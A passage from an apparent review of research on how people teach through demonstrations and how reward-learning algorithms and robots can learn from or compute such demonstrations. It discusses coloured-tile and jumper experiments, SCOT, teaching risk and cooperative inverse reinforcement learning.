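To test whether any of this helped people who were watching, Ho and colleagues showed all 464 demonstrations, eight from each of the 58 people, to new participants online. Each participant watched one demonstration and judged whether each of the three colours was safe. Some read that their partner "knows that you are watching and is trying to show you" which colours were safe, while others did not. Two people saw each demonstration under each instruction. The instruction did not depend on whether the demonstrator had been trying to teach, so many observers believed they were getting a lesson when the demonstrator had only been playing.

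Both factors helped. The odds of a correct judgement were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been showing, and 1.14 times as high when the observer believed that he was being shown, though the second result only just reached statistical significance. Ho and colleagues describe these figures as increases in accuracy, but they are odds ratios from a logistic regression, and the increases in accuracy are smaller. For example, if observers of ordinary play are right 75% of the time, their odds of being correct are 3 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1.5 gives 4.5 to 1, or 82% correct, and multiplying them by 1.14 gives 3.42 to 1, or 77%.

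Observers also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A demonstration from someone who was showing raised confidence by 3.3 points. The instruction that led observers to believe they were being taught raised it by a similar amount, 3.6 points, although it improved their judgements much less than actual teaching did.

If expecting a lesson helps only when there is one, the instruction should have helped more with showing demonstrations than with ordinary play. Ho and colleagues found no significant difference (p = 0.52). But the standard error on that comparison was 0.14, larger than the instruction's effect of 0.13 on the same scale, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference, including one in which the instruction did nothing for people who watched ordinary play. The result therefore doesn't show that expecting teaching is harmless when nobody is teaching.

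Simulated observers produced much the same pattern as the human ones. Even when a simulated observer was unsure whether it was being taught, it learned more from people who were showing than from those who were just doing the task. Milli and Dragan later used the same demonstrations to test robot learners that assume the wrong model of the human demonstrator.

### Risky jumps

On coloured tiles, every move has a predictable result, so a demonstrator can show what she values but not what she expects to happen. For the 2021 paper, Ho and colleagues designed a second game in which green "jumper" tiles sometimes carried the marker over the next tile. In each round the jumpers were either strong, working three times in four, or weak, working one time in four. Players earned 50 points for reaching the goal, and lost 1 point for each step and 10 for landing on a red tile. Eighty people played 16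 rounds each, always knowing whether the jumpers were strong or weak. Forty-one of them also had a partner who would watch and then say which kind the jumpers were. These players won 50 points if their partner was right and lost 50 if their partner was wrong.

An observer can learn about the jumpers by counting how often they work. If he starts at even odds that the jumpers are strong, one successful jump raises that probability to 3/4 and one failure lowers it to 1/4. A jump over a white tile is as informative about the jumpers as a jump over a red one, and it is much safer for the demonstrator.

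He can also ask why she jumped. When she tries to clear a red tile, she loses 2.5 points on average if the jumpers are strong and 7.5 if they are weak. Suppose he thinks an ordinary player would try it 60% of the time with strong jumpers and 10% of the time with weak ones. Just seeing her try raises his belief in strong jumpers from 1/2 to 6/7. If she then fails and lands on the red tile, his belief falls only to 2/3. An observer can therefore still learn from a failed jump that the jumpers are probably strong, provided he thinks about what she was trying to do.

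This let Ho and colleagues test what demonstrators assume about their audience. In their simulations, a demonstrator who plans for an observer that only counts outcomes jumps more often than an ordinary player, but takes no more risks than she has to. A demonstrator who plans for an observer that reasons about intentions also takes extra risks. Human participants with a partner made about 0.7 more jumps per round than those without one, and the odds that a jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. This is the best evidence in the series that demonstrators think about how an observer will interpret their intentions, since the extra risks make little sense otherwise.

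In this game, the model that plans over beliefs also gave a significantly better account of people who were only playing, though the improvement was much smaller than for people who were showing. Perhaps some of them played informatively without being asked, or perhaps the more flexible model fitted quirks in their behaviour that had nothing to do with teaching. Either way, "only doing the task" may not fully describe even people with no partner.

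Ho and colleagues had 320 people watch the demonstrations, each seeing all 16 rounds from one player. The odds of a correct answer more than doubled when the player was showing rather than doing. Telling observers that their partner was trying to teach them had no detectable effect, either on its own (p = 0.90) or in combination with real teaching. Ho and colleagues suggest that observers had less room to benefit because they were choosing between two possibilities instead of eight, and the demonstrations already gave them most of the information they needed. In both games, what the demonstrator did mattered more to observers than knowing that she was teaching.

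### From paid strangers to people with robots

The jumper game is the nearest thing in the series to a replication, with new people and a new task. The results on coloured tiles, in contrast, all go back to the same 58 demonstrators, although they appear in three papers by Ho and colleagues and again in Milli and Dragan. These were online workers on tiny grids, and the experimenters told them to teach and offered them money for it. The experiments therefore show what people can do when they are trying to teach, and reveal little about how often they try when nobody has asked. (No partner's mistakes ever cost the coloured-tile teachers anything. When it came to paying them, Ho and colleagues gave everyone the bonus that a perfect partner would have earned.)

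The demonstrators also had an unusually clear idea of what their partner did not know. They had just learned the same eight reward functions, and they could assume that their partner, a stranger, started out knowing nothing. In the model, the demonstrator even knows the observer's exact belief at every step, which Ho and colleagues admit is rarely true.

A learner can help to close that gap. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), people taught a rule to artificial learners by placing cards. One learner modelled what the teacher believed about it and adapted its feedback when it detected a mistaken belief. People chose more informative cards for this learner than for simpler ones, and tended to finish successfully in fewer steps. They did not place significantly fewer surplus cards or spend less time overall, apparently because many of them found a good enough strategy whichever learner they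 were teaching.

It is also uncertain how much people reason about beliefs. Someone could produce much of the behaviour on the coloured tiles by following a simple rule such as "step on every safe colour", without working out what the observer would infer. *The Cognitive Foundations of Teaching* (2026) argues more generally that traditional explanations confuse the purpose of teaching, which is to help others learn, with how teachers achieve it, and that they overlook simple heuristics like those some non-human animals use to teach. Ho and colleagues, like Shafto and colleagues, do not commit to a particular account of how people reach the answer.

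Risky jumping is harder to produce with a simple rule, and there is some brain evidence that teachers do track what learners believe. Vélez, Chen and colleagues, in *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners’ beliefs*, scanned 28 people while they picked examples to teach others how to answer abstract multiple-choice questions. Brain regions that people use for thinking about other minds represented the learners' beliefs. But these teachers were only choosing examples, as in the rectangle game, and had no task of their own to complete.

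Robotics has taken up planning over an observer's beliefs, but there the robot acts and a person has to work out its goal. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) drops the assumption that the two see the situation the same way. The robot has to translate the planning problem into the observer's point of view before it can judge how clear a plan would be. The coloured-tile task did not need this step because demonstrator and observer looked at the same grid.

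People who teach real robots face a harder task than moving a marker. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, studied people who guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a mug over a table. The robot had to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from both a laptop and people. Attending to all four at once is difficult. If the mug passes the laptop at a different distance each time, the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was busy keeping the mug level.

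Merker and colleagues express this by splitting the single β of the Boltzmann rule into one for each feature:

P(d | θ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(d) + β₂θ₂φ₂(d) + …)

Here φ₁(d) measures the first feature of the demonstration, such as distance from the laptop, θ₁ is how much the person cares about that feature, and β₁ is how carefully they attended to it while demonstrating. If β₁ is close to zero, every value of θ₁ fits the demonstrations equally well. Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, names the doubtful ones, and asks for more demonstrations with those features in mind.

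Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Each gave demonstrations after a plain request, after watching the robot perform the task as it had learned it so far, and after the robot had named the feature it was uncertain about. The robot always named the right feature, so the study tested how people responded, not how well the robot could identify it. Merker and colleagues then combined these demonstrations with earlier ones that neglected the feature, and measured how much the learned reward function improved. On average, it got slightly worse after a plain request (−0.018) and after the robot's performance (−0.016), and improved only when the robot had named the feature (+0.021).

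When the robot named a feature, people reported concentrating on it in their demonstrations. The other features varied more than before, which suggests that people were less careful about those. This resembles the behaviour on the coloured tiles, where teachers used their moves to show the colours that the learner was unsure about. After watching the robot perform, by contrast, people often misjudged what it had failed to understand.

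But the robot benefited only because it had information about which feature each demonstration was aimed at, and weighted the demonstrations accordingly. When Merker and colleagues weighted all demonstrations equally, the improvement of 0.021 became a loss of 0.017. This is probably because someone who concentrates on the laptop is less careful about everything else, and a learner that doesn't account for this will wrongly infer that the other features matter less to her. People using the robot arm had to trade one feature off against another, whereas teachers on the coloured tiles could add information about one colour without giving any up about another. The standard algorithm therefore gained from the tile demonstrations without having to identify them as teaching. Merker and colleagues also applied the weighting in all three conditions, as if people had always concentrated on the right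 feature, and the differences between the conditions were then no longer significant. Twelve people are too few to determine how much of the benefit came from better demonstrations and how much from weighting them by their intended feature.

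## Computing the best demonstrations for a reward learner

The people guiding Merker and colleagues' robot arm taught better once they knew what the robot was missing. To study how much better a teacher could do, computer scientists imagine one who knows the right answer and how the learner draws conclusions, then calculate the smallest set of examples that would teach the learner that answer. They call this machine teaching. This teacher always uses the best set, whereas Shafto and colleagues' Bayesian teacher spreads her choices over several good examples.

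### The fewest examples that are enough

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, studied the problem for concepts, meaning rules that sort items into "yes" and "no". A set of examples teaches a concept if no other concept under consideration fits them. The teaching dimension of a class of concepts is the number of examples that its hardest member needs:

TD(C) = max over c in C of (size of the smallest set of examples that only c fits)

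Goldman and Kearns assume only that the learner never believes anything the examples contradict. The examples must teach every such learner, so the teacher and learner cannot rely on a code agreed beforehand.

Suppose someone has lined up 1,000 avocados from hardest to softest and wants to teach where "ripe" begins. She needs two examples, the last unripe avocado and the first ripe one. A learner who chooses which avocados to ask about can halve the possible thresholds with each question, so it needs about ten questions to narrow down 1,001 thresholds (counting "all ripe" and "none ripe"). A learner who sees avocados in random order needs about 667 on average before it has seen both of the teacher's examples. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) gives the general pattern: after n examples, the learner's error is about 1/n if the examples are random and about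 1/2ⁿ if it chooses them, while a teacher needs only two examples in total.

Goldman and Kearns prove that a teacher needs six examples to teach a rectangle on a grid, the same number that Shafto and colleagues calculated for the rectangle game.

Some simple classes are very hard to teach. Imagine a lawn of 1,000 tiles, at most one of which is off limits. If tile 37 is off limits, the teacher only has to point it out. If every tile is allowed, she has to go through all 1,000, because each safe tile rules out only one alternative. This gives the class a teaching dimension of 1,000, the highest possible for a class of 1,001 concepts. Servedio (2001) later showed in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* that even concepts with short logical formulas can require exponentially many examples.

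A pedagogic learner would need only one example on this lawn. If a tile were off limits, a helpful teacher would have pointed to it, so when she points to a safe tile, the learner can conclude that all the tiles are safe. The teaching dimension therefore measures how many examples a literal learner needs. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) cites theoretical work in which learners who know they are being taught need far fewer examples.

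Finding the smallest set of examples that rules out every wrong concept is a set cover problem. There is probably no fast method that always finds the smallest set. But a greedy teacher, who repeatedly picks the example that rules out the most remaining wrong concepts, always stays within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

### What one choice reveals about a reward function

Since many reward functions fit the same behaviour, someone teaching one of them can't narrow the possibilities down to a single answer. Brown and Niekum therefore ask only that the learner end up with a reward function that leads it to behave correctly. They call the set of all reward functions that make a given way of behaving optimal its behavioural equivalence class. (A reward of zero everywhere belongs to every such class, so they also assume that the learner avoids this answer if it can.)

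Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the colours of the cells a person walks over. If she chooses action a in situation s when she could have chosen b, and she chooses perfectly, the weights w must satisfy

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

Here μ(s, a) lists how much of each feature she would collect on average if she took action a and then behaved optimally, with later amounts counting for less. With two features, the possible weights form a plane, and each choice rules out the weights on one side of a line through zero. With more features, the line becomes a flat surface, and each choice rules out a half-space.

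Brown and Niekum illustrate this with six cells:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Grey | White |
| White | White | White |

The exit also counts as white. Let w be the reward for entering a white cell and g the reward for entering the grey one, with rewards shrinking by 10% for each step of delay. A person in the top right corner could reach the exit in two steps by crossing the grey cell, but she walks around it in four. That is best only if

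0.9w + 0.81w + 0.729w + 0.656w ≥ 0.9g + 0.81w

which simplifies to g ≤ 2.539w. She also heads for the exit when she could keep wandering, so w can't be positive. If a white step costs her 1, a grey step must therefore cost at least 2.54.

Now suppose she starts in the middle of the bottom row. The exit is two steps away through either the grey cell or the white corner cell, and she picks the white one. This shows only that grey is no better than white. The learner might infer a cost of 2 for grey, and would then cross it when starting from the top right. If grey actually costs 4, that route costs 4.41 in total, compared with 3.10 for the longer one.

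Both walks are optimal, but the learner can get everything it needs from the one that starts at the top right. Only the direction of the weights matters, since doubling them changes nothing. The walk from the top right narrows the possible directions to a range of 21.5° out of 360°, compared with 45° for the walk from the bottom row.

### From shrinking the possibilities to covering them

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) gave the first method for choosing such demonstrations. The algorithm draws many random weights and, for each place where a demonstration could start, counts how many would still fit after the learner saw that demonstration. It picks the demonstration that leaves the fewest, then repeats until the remaining share is small enough. When the teacher has a single best action in every situation, this greedy method achieves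 at least 63% of the best possible reduction in the number of remaining weights.

Cakmak and Lopes tried the algorithm on two small maps. On the first, a traveller could reach the goal over light or dark ground. When both carried the same penalty, the algorithm started the demonstration at the furthest square from which the two routes were equally long. When dark ground carried a higher penalty, it chose a square where the long light route was only just better than the short dark one. Learners who saw demonstrations from random starting points needed on average 16 times as many to do about as well as learners who saw the algorithm's choices. On the second map, which had two goals, they needed eight times as many.

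Brown and Niekum found a flaw in this method. If two actions are equally good and the teacher demonstrates both, the weights must lie exactly on a line, or on a flat surface if there are more features. Random samples almost never land there, so the algorithm finds no samples that fit and stops, even if the learner doesn't know what to do elsewhere on the map. Estimating the remaining share also becomes unreliable when there are many features.

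Their own algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching or SCOT, avoids the estimate:

1. Find the best behaviour under the true reward function, and calculate the features that each action leads to.
2. List all the half-spaces that the weights must lie in for this behaviour to be best.
3. Remove any half-space that the others already imply.
4. Generate demonstrations from every possible starting point and note which of the remaining half-spaces each one reveals.
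5. Pick the demonstration that reveals the most, then the one that adds the most to it, and so on until the learner has seen them all.

In the six-cell example, the third step leaves two half-spaces, w ≤ 0 and g ≤ 2.539w. The walk from the top right reveals both, so the algorithm stops after one demonstration.

Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random nine-by-nine grids with eight features. Each demonstration was a single action in a single cell.

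| Method | Actions shown | Cells where the learner then acted wrongly | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cakmak and Lopes, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 seconds |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 second |
| Random | 17.7 | 10.1% | none |

SCOT was far faster than the older method and left the learner with far fewer errors. But about the same number of random demonstrations still taught the right action in nine cells out of ten. Careful selection mattered most for the remaining tenth, which probably included many of the close decisions that random demonstrations tend to miss.

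(Brown and Niekum state that SCOT comes within a factor of 1 − 1/e of the smallest possible set. That factor really applies to covering as much as possible with a fixed number of demonstrations. For covering everything, greedy selection has the weaker logarithmic guarantee that Goldman and Kearns cite.)

SCOT can also serve as a benchmark for learners that ask their own questions. On 100 random grids, a learner that asked about the situations where its mistakes might lose the most reward performed nearly as well as SCOT. A learner that asked where it was least sure which action to take ended up no better than one that asked at random.

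In both algorithms the teacher always acts optimally, so she can choose little besides where to start. *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments* (Walsh and Goschin, 2012) studies a teacher who is free to change her behaviour to teach different parts of the environment. The people who looped back and forth over coloured tiles used some of this freedom.

### A learner that expects well-chosen demonstrations

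SCOT is designed for a literal learner. Brown and Niekum also built a pedagogic one, BIO-IRL, which looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrations both optimal and informative. It multiplies the usual probability of the actions by an extra term:

P(D | R) ∝ exp(−λ × gap(D, R)) × Π P(a | s, R)

For each candidate reward function R, the learner runs SCOT to find the demonstrations an ideal teacher would have given if R were true. The gap is how much more informative those demonstrations would have been than the actual ones. The parameter λ measures how confident the learner is that someone chose the demonstrations well, and when λ = 0 the learner is an ordinary literal learner.

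In the six-cell example, suppose the learner sees only the walk from the middle of the bottom row. If the penalty for grey were 4, a good teacher would have started at the top right, where one walk is enough to teach everything. If the penalty were 2, the best route from the top right would cross grey, and no single walk would be enough. The teacher would need one walk to show that grey is worse than white and another to show that it isn't bad enough to justify a long detour. The walk from the bottom row would then be a sensible first lesson, so a learner that expects good teaching will lean towards 2. The learner has no good reason to lean that way if the person just happened to be standing in the bottom row.

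Brown and Niekum tested BIO-IRL on a simulated task of moving balls on a table into one of four bins, with 50 random sets of preferences about the bins. It learned from fewer demonstrations than the literal version. However, SCOT had chosen all the demonstrations, so they came from exactly the kind of teacher BIO-IRL assumes, and setting λ to 100 made that assumption strong. The experiment therefore shows what a learner can gain when its assumption is correct, but not how it would do with a human teacher or with someone who wasn't teaching at all.

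### How close people come to the optimum

Cakmak and Lopes measured how well people choose demonstrations by asking 80 online workers to teach a robot to cross the two maps. Each person did one of four tasks. When they clicked on a square, the program drew the best path from it, so they only had to decide where to start. The best teacher would win four dollars.

Half of the participants also received advice to show all the types of terrain and to choose places where the alternatives were nearly as good, because a learner gains little from a path if the alternatives are obviously bad. Uncertainty in the table is the share of possible weights that still fitted the participants' demonstrations.

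| Task | Optimal teachers, no advice | Optimal teachers, with advice | Uncertainty, no advice | Uncertainty, with advice | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both terrains cost the same | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Dark terrain costs ten times as much | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.0006 |
| Two equally good goals | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.035 |
| One goal worth twice the other | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.027 |

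Without advice, only 5 people in 40 taught optimally, and with advice 17 did. Average uncertainty fell in every task but remained well above the minimum. The groups were small, and only the difference in the second task was statistically significant. (Cakmak and Lopes name the third task in their text, but the p-value they report for it is 0.07.)

Many of the mistakes came from plausible ideas about teaching. Some people thought the longest path was the most informative, others started too close to the goal, and some gave too few demonstrations. The advice was the same for every task, whereas Merker and colleagues' robot made specific requests. *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014) also proposes using teaching algorithms to help people teach.

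Even people who were trying to teach, and could win money for it, rarely chose what an ideal teacher would have chosen. This could mislead learners like BIO-IRL. With a high λ, such a learner would treat starting points as informative even when people had picked them for mistaken reasons. The study had no comparison group who only did the task, so it can't show how much trying to teach improved people's choices.

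### When the teacher is wrong about the learner

An optimal demonstration is optimal for a particular learner. In Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, the learner can't see everything that matters to the teacher. Their simplest example is a row of five cells with these rewards:

| Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
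|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The teacher has to move at every step, so her best plan is to go right and alternate between cells 4 and 5, which earns 0.75 per step in the long run. But the learner can only tell whether it is in the middle cell. It tries to visit that cell as often as the teacher does, and it can do this equally well by going left and alternating between cells 1 and 2, which earns −0.75.

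The teacher can reduce the worst-case loss by alternating between cells 3 and 4. The learner's worst way of matching this demonstration is to alternate between cells 2 and 3, which earns −0.25. But a learner that copies the teacher correctly now earns only 0.25. If the learner is equally likely to copy correctly or match in the worst way, it earns zero on average from either demonstration.

Haug and colleagues measure the problem with a quantity they call teaching risk:

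ρ = max of w* · v, over all v of length at most 1 that the learner cannot see

Here w* is the vector of true weights, scaled to length 1. If the learner matches the teacher on everything it can see, the difference between its reward and the teacher's is at most ρ times the distance between their full feature counts. In the five-cell example, ρ is 1, the highest possible value, because the only cell the learner recognises has no reward. If the teacher also makes the learner aware of cell 5, ρ falls to 0.77, and adding cell 1 lowers it to 0.45.

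Haug and colleagues' solution is for the teacher to teach features as well as demonstrate. This could mean installing another sensor on a robot or pointing out something a person had overlooked. Their algorithm adds whichever available feature lowers the teaching risk most. The teacher needs to know what the learner can't see, but not how it learns. In simulated grids, the algorithm did much better than adding features at random, and nearly as well as a much slower method that simulated the learner's response to each feature.

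A learner may also have preferences of its own. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot showing a vegetarian how to roast a chicken. In the paper's simulations, learners could collect stars worth 1 point or plus signs worth 0.9. The best plan was to go to the nearest star and stay there, but some learners avoided the area around the stars. Such a learner earned an average of 0.01 when the teacher ignored this preference and demonstrated how to collect stars. It earned 7.20 when the teacher took the preference into account, close to the 8.00 earned by a learner with no such preferences. Taking preferences into account helped less when learners avoided more places, and those that also kept well away from the plus signs averaged 1.30.

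In both cases, the teacher may do better by demonstrating something other than her own best behaviour. A learner that took the lesson about plus signs literally would conclude that she prefers them to stars. It would do well in its own situation but have the wrong idea of what she wants.

A teacher who doesn't know the learner's preferences can infer some of them by watching what the learner does after each lesson. Tschiatschek and colleagues tested two ways of using this feedback to adjust the next demonstration, and both came close to the results of a teacher who knew the preferences from the start. They note that without this feedback, the teacher can generally do no better than one who ignores preferences.

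*Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to a driving simulator and compares three teachers. The first is given the exact rule by which the learner updates its beliefs. Under certain conditions, the number of demonstrations it needs grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy. The second has no information about the learner's method, but regularly tests the learner and then demonstrates the task where the learner's expected reward differs most from the teacher's. The third picks demonstrations at random.

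The learner could already avoid cars and stones, and had to learn about grass, pedestrians and carpool lanes. It learned much faster from the teacher who relied on tests than from random demonstrations, and on the carpool lane this teacher did better than the fully informed one. She mostly chose roads that involved skills the learner lacked.

The teacher's method failed when the learner could not represent what was being taught. In another version, driving in the carpool lane was good unless police were present, in which case it was very bad. The learner gave each feature a separate weight, so it could not express this combination. The teacher tracked the learner's failures but not their cause, so it kept demonstrating this road, and the learner ended up worse overall than with random demonstrations. A learner that could also represent combinations of features did not have this problem.

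### When the learner is a person

In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lee, Admoni and Simmons tested whether demonstrations that are ideal for an algorithm also work for people. Participants watched a simulated agent in three simple games and then had to find the best path in new situations. In one game, a robot earned 26 points for delivering a package, and lost 3 for entering mud and 1 for every action. If the robot delivers the package in ten actions, including two to get around mud, an ideal learner can infer that the delivery earns at least 10 points and that entering mud loses at least 2.

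In the first study, 54 people saw two or three demonstrations per game with low, medium or the highest possible information. SCOT chose the highest-information ones. People who saw SCOT's demonstrations found the best path in 61% of tests, compared with 65% for medium and 67% for low information. The differences were not statistically significant, and they give no evidence that SCOT helped. People also tended to rate the more informative demonstrations as less informative.

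The same measure of information did predict how hard the test questions were. If many weights would lead to the same path, a person can find that path with only a rough idea of the rewards. Across both studies, people found the best path in 89% of the easy tests, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones. Lee and colleagues had correctly identified which decisions depended on fine distinctions in the rewards, but showing people those decisions didn't reliably teach them the distinctions.

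In the second study, another 108 people saw five demonstrations per game. Some saw demonstrations with little visual clutter, in which consecutive scenes were as similar as possible so that the important change stood out. They found the best path in 45% of the hard tests, compared with 31% for people who saw cluttered and dissimilar scenes. Going from easy to difficult demonstrations made no overall difference. On the hard tests, people who had seen only highly informative demonstrations did better (46%) than those who had worked up to them (34%).

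One reason SCOT didn't help may be that people first had to work out what kind of thing there was to learn, whereas two or three well-chosen examples may be enough for an algorithm that already knows it is looking for weights. In their comments, some participants described weighing costs and rewards, as inverse reinforcement learning assumes, while others described memorising patterns and copying the moves. Comments about costs and rewards were much more common in the second study, where people saw more demonstrations.

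## Robots that assume their user is teaching

In machine teaching, the teacher only wants the learner to learn. Someone who shares a kitchen with a robot has a more practical motive, because a robot that knows which dish she wants can help her cook it. The case for building a pedagogic learner starts from this motive, because if people choose some of their actions to inform a robot, a robot that treats everything they do as just work on the task will miss part of what they are showing it.

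Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described the situation as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same score, which makes it a common-payoff game, but only the human knows what earns it. Both try to maximise the expected value of

R(s₀, h₀, r₀; θ) + γR(s₁, h₁, r₁; θ) + γ²R(s₂, h₂, r₂; θ) + …

where s is the situation, h and r are the actions of the human and the robot, γ makes later rewards count for less, and θ stands for what the human wants. The robot starts with a prior over θ and has to learn the rest from what she does.

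Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the game to fix two flaws in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that watches someone get her morning coffee and adopts her reward function will try to get coffee for itself. In the game, the robot is rewarded when she gets her coffee. Second, the ordinary method assumes she is making coffee efficiently, which is a poor way to teach. A better teacher would show the robot where she keeps the spare coffee and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hotplate too long. The game lets her do this whenever it leads to more reward.

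### Why an expert can be a poor demonstrator

In the paper's example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose the robot expects an expert, someone who simply makes the most valuable items she can. An expert makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5, and has a reason to make one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. If her true θ is 0.49, her choices work out as follows:

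| She makes | Value of her items | Robot then makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The same reasoning applies whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that expert behaviour is not always the best reply to a robot that expects an expert. The proof shows only that such cases exist. In this one the average gain is small, with the total rising from 69 to about 69.3 when averaged over all values of θ.

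They also ran a larger simulation, in which a human moved around a grid and the robot then had to collect rewards from a random starting point. An expert goes straight to the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns little about anything else. The instructive human instead picks the path with the highest value of

reward(path) − η × ‖φ(path) − φ(θ)‖²

Here φ(path) counts the features the path visits, φ(θ) is the average count the robot would expect from someone with preferences θ, and η sets how much she cares about matching that count. In the paper's illustration, she visits both high-reward areas.

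The simulation measured regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate of the reward function instead of the true one. Over 500 random reward functions, regret was lower after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones, with either three or ten features (p < 0.0001). Regret was lowest when the robot expected the human to be moderately reliable. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many reward functions that predict the same path.

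The robot in this experiment was a literal learner throughout, so the whole reduction in regret came from better teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach in this way, and that a robot which assumes expert behaviour will then be wrong about them. That is a prediction about people, and every human in the simulation was a program. (People on the coloured tiles did depart from efficient routes, but the experimenters had asked them to teach.)

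### What a pause can mean

Fisac and colleagues worked out what happens when the robot expects such teaching. In their example, a human wants either soup or salad and can't or won't tell the robot which. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped tomatoes, toasted bread and chopped spinach. Both players can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast.

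In the paper's example, the user wants soup, but the robot initially believes that she wants salad. She takes the same actions with a pedagogic robot as with a literal one, and on her second turn she does nothing. The pedagogic robot reasons that she would have added spinach if she had wanted salad, so it concludes that she wants soup and they finish the recipe. The literal robot assumes that she is acting as if it already knew the recipe, so the pause isn't enough to change its belief, and it doesn't end up making soup.

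Fisac and colleagues then calculated how often each kind of team would succeed when there were four possible recipes, all equally likely at the start. As before, a higher β means the human chooses more reliably.

| Human's reliability | Literal human and robot | Pedagogic human and robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

The advantage is large unless the human is very unreliable. But the humans are all simulated, and each behaves exactly as its robot assumes. Both the human and the robot change between the columns, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the gain comes from the human teaching and how much from the robot expecting it.

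The two players must also agree on what each signal means. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Pressing red to ask for the red object is the obvious convention, but pressing red to ask for the blue one works just as well if both players expect it. Their method can therefore have several solutions, like the linked equations in the rectangle game, and they suggest that people usually settle on the most obvious one.

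### Making the game small enough to solve

Finding the best strategies for such games used to be impractical for all but the smallest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had shown that a single planner could choose for both players, but this planner has to consider every rule that the human might follow, such as "bread if I want a sandwich, tomatoes if I want soup". If she has A actions to choose from, the robot has B and there are K recipes, the planner has

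Aᴷ × B

options at each step. With two ingredients, each player can prepare either one or do nothing, so A and B are both 3. Six recipes then give 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 options.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the exponential part. The human knows the recipe and can see everything that has happened, so once the planner has fixed how the robot will respond to each of her actions, it can calculate her best action for each recipe without trying out the other rules. That leaves only the robot's 3 options. The method still finds the optimal strategies, and it also works for humans who make mistakes, as long as their choices depend on how good each action is, given what the robot will do next.

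With three recipes, the older exact method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a six-recipe problem in about 0.3 seconds. Adding ingredients made the problem harder for both methods than adding recipes did, but the new method took five seconds to solve a three-ingredient problem that the older one had not solved in two hours. Malik and colleagues also adapted two approximate methods, and one of the problems solved with them had about ten billion possible states.

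The human wants either a sandwich (meat and two portions of bread) or soup (meat, bread and two portions of tomato). In one of the solutions, the robot starts with meat. A literal human who wants soup then picks any of the three ingredients at random, and one who wants a sandwich picks meat or bread at random. If she picks bread, a literal robot that started at even odds gives the sandwich a probability of only 3/5. In the pedagogic solution, she picks tomato if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing meant soup in Fisac and colleagues' kitchen example, but it means sandwich here, because its meaning depends on what she would have done if she had wanted the other dish.

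Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid most of the planning for games in which each goal has its own best first move and the human gives up nothing by signalling. In their example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes. They have already stacked one block on another, and each will add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

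Suppose she wants A, but a literal robot's belief in A is only 0.2. The robot will complete B wherever she puts her block. If she puts it at the side, the robot's belief in A can rise to at most 1/3, the same kind of limit as in the grass example, so it puts its own block on top. If she puts hers on top, the robot puts its own at the side.

A pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted B would have put her block on top, because a block at the side might have made a literal robot think she wanted A. It therefore takes a block at the side as a sign that she wants A. The sign is stronger when she chooses more carefully, which corresponds to a higher β. If she plans for a literal robot that chooses with β = 1, the pedagogic robot's belief in A reaches 0.71 when her β is 5, but only 0.31 when her β is 1, and in that case she gets the wrong shape.

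Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning is enough to give an optimal solution in these games, and that computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals and actions. They checked their results on the block example, again with a simulated human.

### Which player makes the difference

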